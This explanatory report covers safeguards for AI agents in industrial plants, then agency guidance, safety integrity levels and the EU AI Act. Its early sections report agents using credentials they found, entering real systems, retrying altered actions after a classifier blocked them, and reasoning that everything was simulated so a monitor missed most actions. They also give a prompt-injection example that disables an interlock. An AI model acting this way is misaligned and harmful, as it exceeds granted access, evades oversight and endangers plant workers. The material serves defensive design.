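An agent may also gain access that nobody meant to give it. Mythos 5 and Gemini both used login details that they found during their runs. A plant that restricts an agent's own account but leaves an engineer's password in a shared maintenance file does little to restrict the agent. Anthropic's security work in 2026 included reducing the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to sensitive systems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

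Backups limit the damage when a permission turns out to be too broad, provided the agent's account can't delete them too. Staff should practise restoring data from them so they don't have to ask the agent whether recovery is possible. Backups can't make stolen records secret again or undo physical damage.

The software that carries out commands should require approval for irreversible steps. Lemkin's rule about permission failed because it relied on the model to follow it. A database can instead block the deletion of anything important until a second person confirms it, and a controller can hold a command in the same way.

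Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a separate classifier can block an action before it runs. Anthropic tested this mode on the records of its incidents and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, probably because that run looked like a normal security exercise. In replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a slightly different version of the action. After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user, which seems a sensible rule for a plant's validator as well.

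An agent in a plant could easily be wrong about its surroundings, because engineers usually try it on a simulator or digital twin first. If someone later connects it to the real controller without changing its instructions, it may treat real pumps as simulated ones. Separate networks and passwords for the twin and the plant would keep test commands from reaching real equipment.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated and that the task can be solved. It also wants limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If a description turns out to be false, the model has to guess what its author intended. For the same reason, "Do not start pump B" is safer than "pump B is disconnected".

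Agents also need to be able to give up a task without penalty. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a misconfigured command prevented it. When the researchers gave the internal research model a working, penalty-free way to stop, it quit within four turns of losing its target in every replay. The equivalent in a plant is letting the agent hand an alarm to an operator without lowering its completion rate.

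Anthropic's experiments show why a reviewer should check independent logs, which the equipment or network writes and the agent can't change, before reading the agent's explanation. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself based on a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The reasoning is still worth keeping, though. In the incident with the internal research model, the actions alone did not look harmful to the monitor, which caught the incident only because the model's reasoning mentioned the harm.

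Someone also has to read the logs. The two affected companies that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that had entered real systems, about 1 in 23,500, though the rate among runs with an open connection could be much higher. The search missed the January run by Opus 4.6, which wasn't discovered until August. A failure this rare would probably not appear in a few hundred trials before installation, so a plant would have to keep checking after the agent starts work. For pump B, the plant can simply compare each reported start with the current drawn by the motor.

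## Official guidance and law on AI in plants

Government cyber security agencies also recommend least privilege, independent logs and human approval for irreversible steps. They published guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025 and on agents in May 2026. Neither document is legally binding. Stricter requirements come from safety standards that predate language models and, in the European Union, from the AI Act, which legislators amended in July 2026.

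### The December 2025 guidance

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US agency CISA and Australia's cyber security centre, published the first document on 3 December 2025. CISA and its partners organise their advice around four principles:

1. Understand AI. Staff should know how models fail and keep the skills to run the plant without them.
2. Consider the use of AI in the plant. A company should first check whether an established technology would do the job.
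3. Establish governance and assurance. The company should assign responsibilities and test the system away from production first.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices. Operators should monitor the system and plan for its failure.

The second principle comes with a fictional example, a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator sets targets before choosing the system, including 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. False alarms must be "rare", but the example gives no figure. The agencies advise comparing false alarms with the number of real faults, which matters when faults are rare. Suppose a generator has a developing fault on 1 day in 1,000. If a detector catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days, about 91% of its alarms will be false.

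Model drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs when the plant no longer matches the data a model was trained on. The cause is usually a change in the process, rather than in a sensor as in the sawmill. If the plant replaces pump A with one whose motor draws half the current, a predictor trained on the old pump may report a fault every day. CISA and its partners advise operators to define safe operating bounds, log the system's inputs and outputs, and retest the model regularly. Operators should also decide in advance how poor the model's results must be before the plant goes back to equipment without AI.

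The agencies warn that AI can also be used to bypass safety processes. An attacker might tamper with a model's data or use prompt injection, which means planting text that the model treats as an instruction. For example, a false line in a maintenance record saying that an engineer has approved switching off an interlock could lead an agent to switch it off, if it has the authority to do so. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system, which has no permanent connection back in. This works for a system that only gives advice, but an agent that starts pumps needs some route into the plant, so it can't have the full protection of this design.

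### Safety decisions and manual operation

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

The agencies use "safety" in the narrow sense of functional safety, which concerns physical harm and the equipment that must work correctly to prevent it. Their sentence therefore doesn't rule out an agent that starts pump B to keep production going while a separate interlock protects the reactor. The agencies do advise against letting a language model decide whether to override that interlock. They offer no test for decisions that protect both production and people, such as cutting the feed after a loss of cooling.

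The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They want people involved in critical actions, and they want AI to have only limited control of equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. They also want operators to be able to check an AI system's output by other means, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. In the kiln example, weighing a few boards would have been enough.

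Every process that uses AI should have a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and the plant's emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI system. Operators lose manual skills they don't use, so a documented fallback may not work if they never practise it. A plant could test the fallback by switching the agent off for one shift a month.

The agencies' advice on suppliers would be useful to a buyer of Schneider's agents. Among other things, they advise buyers to ask for control over when AI features are on and to require the supplier to report any sign that its system can give improper advice.

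### What the agencies added about agents

Six agencies from five of those countries then wrote advice specifically on agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) (the initials stand for the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre) mainly concerns ordinary IT and refers readers with plants to the December guidance. The agencies sort the risks into five groups, to which the right-hand column adds plant examples:

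| Risk group | What can go wrong | Example in a plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job requires | An alarm adviser can also edit the control program |
| Design and configuration | Software checks a permission at start-up and never again | The agent can still start pump B after maintenance has begun |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to maximise running time postpones an inspection |
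| Structure | An error spreads through connected agents and tools | A wrong diagnosis leads a second agent to order the wrong part |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused an action | Three agents contributed to a setpoint change and their logs don't match |

The agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates. An employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The employee has no authority to delete the logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them. In a plant, a contractor who is not allowed to start a pump could similarly ask an agent to start it. Least privilege only partly solves this, because the agent may need that permission for its real job. The software also has to check who is making each request.

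ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore recommend giving each agent its own identity, checking its authority at every request, and using login details that expire when the job is done. No agent should be able to change its own privileges. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

They advise organisations to give agents limited access at first, extend it in stages, and reduce the agents' autonomy again after failures. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Starting a pump that cools a reactor is not such a task, so on this advice Schneider's monitoring agent would recommend corrective actions without starting them, which is how Emerson's agents already work.

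For accountability, the agencies want a single audit log that covers all agents and that the agents can't write to. They also want a policy that states who owns the risk and who is legally accountable.

The agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, and redundant agents to check one another's outputs. This advice is weaker than the rest because a second agent that shares the first one's model and data may add little, as with the judge in *OperAItor*.

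### Safety integrity levels

Neither document gives a figure for how reliable a safety function must be. Engineers take that figure from IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511, which applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries. A safety function is one defined response to one danger, such as closing the feed valve within five seconds if the reactor reaches 180 °C. Each time the reactor reaches that temperature, it places a demand on the function.

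The standards sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by their average probability of failure on demand:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

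These bands apply to functions that are needed no more than about once a year. For functions in frequent or constant use, the standards instead limit the rate of dangerous failures, from fewer than one per 100,000 hours at SIL 1 to fewer than one per 100 million hours at SIL 4.

The required level depends on the danger. Suppose that the reactor would overheat once in ten years without the safety function, and the company tolerates an explosion at most once in 5,000 years. Then

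required probability = tolerable frequency / demand frequency = 0.0002 / 0.1 = 0.002

The function may fail on at most 1 in 500 demands, which puts it in SIL 2.

For a valve or a sensor, engineers can estimate the probability from its failure rate:

probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until someone tests the part, and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a hidden failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. If a valve sticks unnoticed once in 250 years and staff test it annually, the result is 0.004 × 1 / 2 = 0.002. That uses up the whole allowance and leaves nothing for the sensor and the logic, so the engineers would have to test the valve more often or install a second one.

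### Why engineers keep language models out of the safety system

A language model has no comparable λ. It doesn't wear out, and its errors come from what it learned, so the same unusual input may produce the same error every time. IEC 61508 treats software faults as design errors and tries to prevent them through a controlled process in which developers write exact requirements, trace each one to the code that fulfils it, and test that code. Nobody can trace a requirement to specific parameters among the 32 billion in EXAONE Deep. The 2010 edition of the standard also advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above.

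Testing the finished model is an alternative. About 300 independent trials without a failure would support SIL 2, and about 3,000 would support SIL 3. Running that many is feasible in a simulator, but making them represent the faults that will really occur is much harder. The best result so far, the 15 simulated runs that Claude Sonnet 5 rescued in Alhazmi's study, is compatible with a failure rate as high as 18%, which is too high even for SIL 1.

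Another reason to keep the model outside the safety system is that protection should be independent of process control. If one agent ran both, a single false reading could lead it to cause a dangerous condition and then fail to respond to it. A safety function that compares a temperature with a limit also doesn't need to process language.

An agent outside the safety system still affects the calculation. If its mistakes make the reactor overheat twice as often, a safety function with the same probability of failure will allow an explosion once in 2,500 years instead of once in 5,000. Engineers also can't assume that a capable agent makes up for a weaker safety function. Under IEC 61511, they can credit the basic process control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk unless they build it to the standard for safety systems.

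### Standards for AI in safety work

AI standards and functional safety standards have developed largely separately. In December 2025, CISA and its partners noted that international AI standards were mostly written for IT, and that AI systems might not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. The standards they listed, from the European body ETSI, cover cyber security rather than the probability that a safety function fails.

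ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the two main international standards bodies published in 2024, covers the use of AI in safety-related systems. It classifies AI technology by how well existing safety methods can handle it, and separately by its role, from making decisions within a safety function to having no influence on one. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements for products to meet. The standards bodies intend to set these in a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

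Engineers already have methods for analysing an agent without assigning it a failure rate. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers look for commands that would be unsafe in some situations even if every component works as designed. For pump B, an engineer would consider what happens if the agent starts it during maintenance, doesn't start it when cooling fails, starts it too late or stops it too soon. Each answer can become a rule for the validator. Asking the same questions about the sawmill would have identified drying for too long as a danger.

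### When the EU's AI Act applies

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It can be a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. It can also have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, includes safety components in the management and operation of water, gas, heating and electricity supply.

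Chemical production is not on that list. An agent that monitors pump A would therefore probably be high-risk only if a manufacturer supplied it as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a pressure vessel. Other EU law, including the rules on major-accident hazards, applies to the plant either way.

Much depends on what a safety component is, and legislators changed the definition in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component now qualifies if either of two conditions holds:

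- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers them.

Systems used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, automation or user assistance don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An energy agent that switches off idle lights is clearly outside the definition, but one that lowers a reactor's cooling to save power may be inside it, even though the supplier sells it as an optimiser. The definition doesn't specify whether to assume that the plant's interlocks work when judging the danger, which could decide whether the agent is covered.

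The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules. These are the main dates as of December 2026:

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency |
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including heating and electricity (originally August 2026) |
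| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already in service before the Act's rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to install a system early and then leave it unchanged, which may be a poor way to run software that needs regular updates.

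### Machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a 2006 directive. Legislators originally meant AI safety components in machines to meet both this regulation and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In July 2026 they removed machinery from the direct scope of those requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, a manufacturer will then in principle need one assessment instead of two.

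Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers without equivalent protection in the meantime. It describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake doesn't engage, and nobody can later establish whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The Machinery Regulation does require an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, although it is debatable whether that covers a model that stays fixed after training. It has nothing comparable to the AI Act's requirements on training data.

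The AI Act's rules for products don't apply until 2 August 2028 either, so the gap is smaller than it looks. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its AI requirements on the same day as other regulated products. The main risks are that the Commission is late or writes weaker requirements.

### The boilers at Dåva

The Dåva combined heat and power plant in Umeå, northern Sweden, supplies enough heat for about 18,000 homes. Umeå University and the plant's owner, Umeå Energi, are developing an AI system to predict boiler leaks there. In Umeå University's *Umeå first city in Sweden to use responsible AI* (2026), the legal researcher Rachele Carli says that any AI used at the plant is "automatically classified" as high-risk, because the plant is critical to safety.

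Carli's statement is too broad. It dates from February 2026, before the amendment, but even the original Annex III covered only safety components, not every AI system in a heating plant. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, likewise describes a "narrow gateway" with several conditions that a system must all meet. A program that forecasts heat demand to save fuel would normally not be covered.

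The leak predictor is harder to classify. Umeå University's *A trustworthy decision support system for energy management at Umeå Energi* presents the system's aim as better predictions and less unplanned downtime, which suggests a system for efficiency, but it also says the system will improve "operational safety". A leaking boiler tube can damage the tubes around it, and the definition of a safety component covers property as well as people. A recital in the original Act gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example of such a component.

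The second condition, whether a failure endangers anyone, depends on how the plant uses the system. A missed leak leaves the staff no worse off than before if Dåva keeps its existing inspections and automatic protection, but it could put people at risk if the plant inspects the boilers less often because it trusts the predictions.

| Use of AI at a heating plant | Likely status |
| --- | --- |
| Forecasting heat demand to save fuel | Not high-risk |
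| Predicting leaks to plan repairs, with all other protection unchanged | Arguable either way |
| Predicting leaks to decide whether staff may work near a boiler | High-risk |
| Shutting a boiler down when a leak becomes dangerous | High-risk |

The law firm Cuatrecasas reports the Commission's view that a system can be high-risk even if it only advises a human, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* mentions an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, which Umeå Energi might be able to use.

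Timing could matter more than these arguments, because the project ends on 1 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses begin to apply. If the system is in service before the rules apply and its design doesn't change significantly afterwards, most of the high-risk obligations might never apply to it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply regardless. Umeå Energi belongs to the municipality, so a lawyer would have to establish whether it counts as a public authority.

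The project team is nevertheless designing the system to meet the high-risk rules, with documentation, human oversight and reasoning that staff can follow step by step. This is sensible even if the law doesn't require it, because an operator who can see why the system predicts a leak can more easily notice when the prediction is based on a faulty sensor.

### Too vague or too slow

Dåva illustrates the complaint that the rules are vague, because a legal specialist and the text of the Act lead to different answers. Mark Weir of the security company Check Point, who welcomed the 2026 changes, says in ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’* that well-intentioned organisations struggle to turn broad principles into consistent practice without clear guidance.

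Broad wording is defensible because one text has to cover dams, paper mills and refineries, whose timing and safety requirements differ greatly. It works fairly well in the agencies' voluntary advice, because each plant can add its own figures. It works less well in the AI Act, because a company has to know whether it has legal duties. The European Commission has responded with practical examples in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted a final version by December 2026.

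The complaint about speed is easier to document. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. LG released at least six language models in those 41 months.

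When Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, proposed the postponement, she argued that standards and guidelines should be ready before the obligations apply, and that the Commission was not backing down from the rules (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). Having the standards ready first is reasonable, since a company can hardly prepare for requirements that nobody has specified. But the new dates are fixed, so if the remaining standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them.

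Some of the delay also came from a dispute over who should regulate industrial AI. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, writes that the European Parliament wanted to exempt all regulated product sectors from the Act, because they were already heavily regulated and a second layer would duplicate costs. The negotiations nearly failed over this disagreement.

Faster legislation would change little for many industrial agents. An agent that drafts work orders or suggests why a turbine has stalled may never count as a safety component, in which case the high-risk rules won't apply to it. The plant would then have to rely on the agencies' voluntary advice and its own analysis of what the agent could do wrong.
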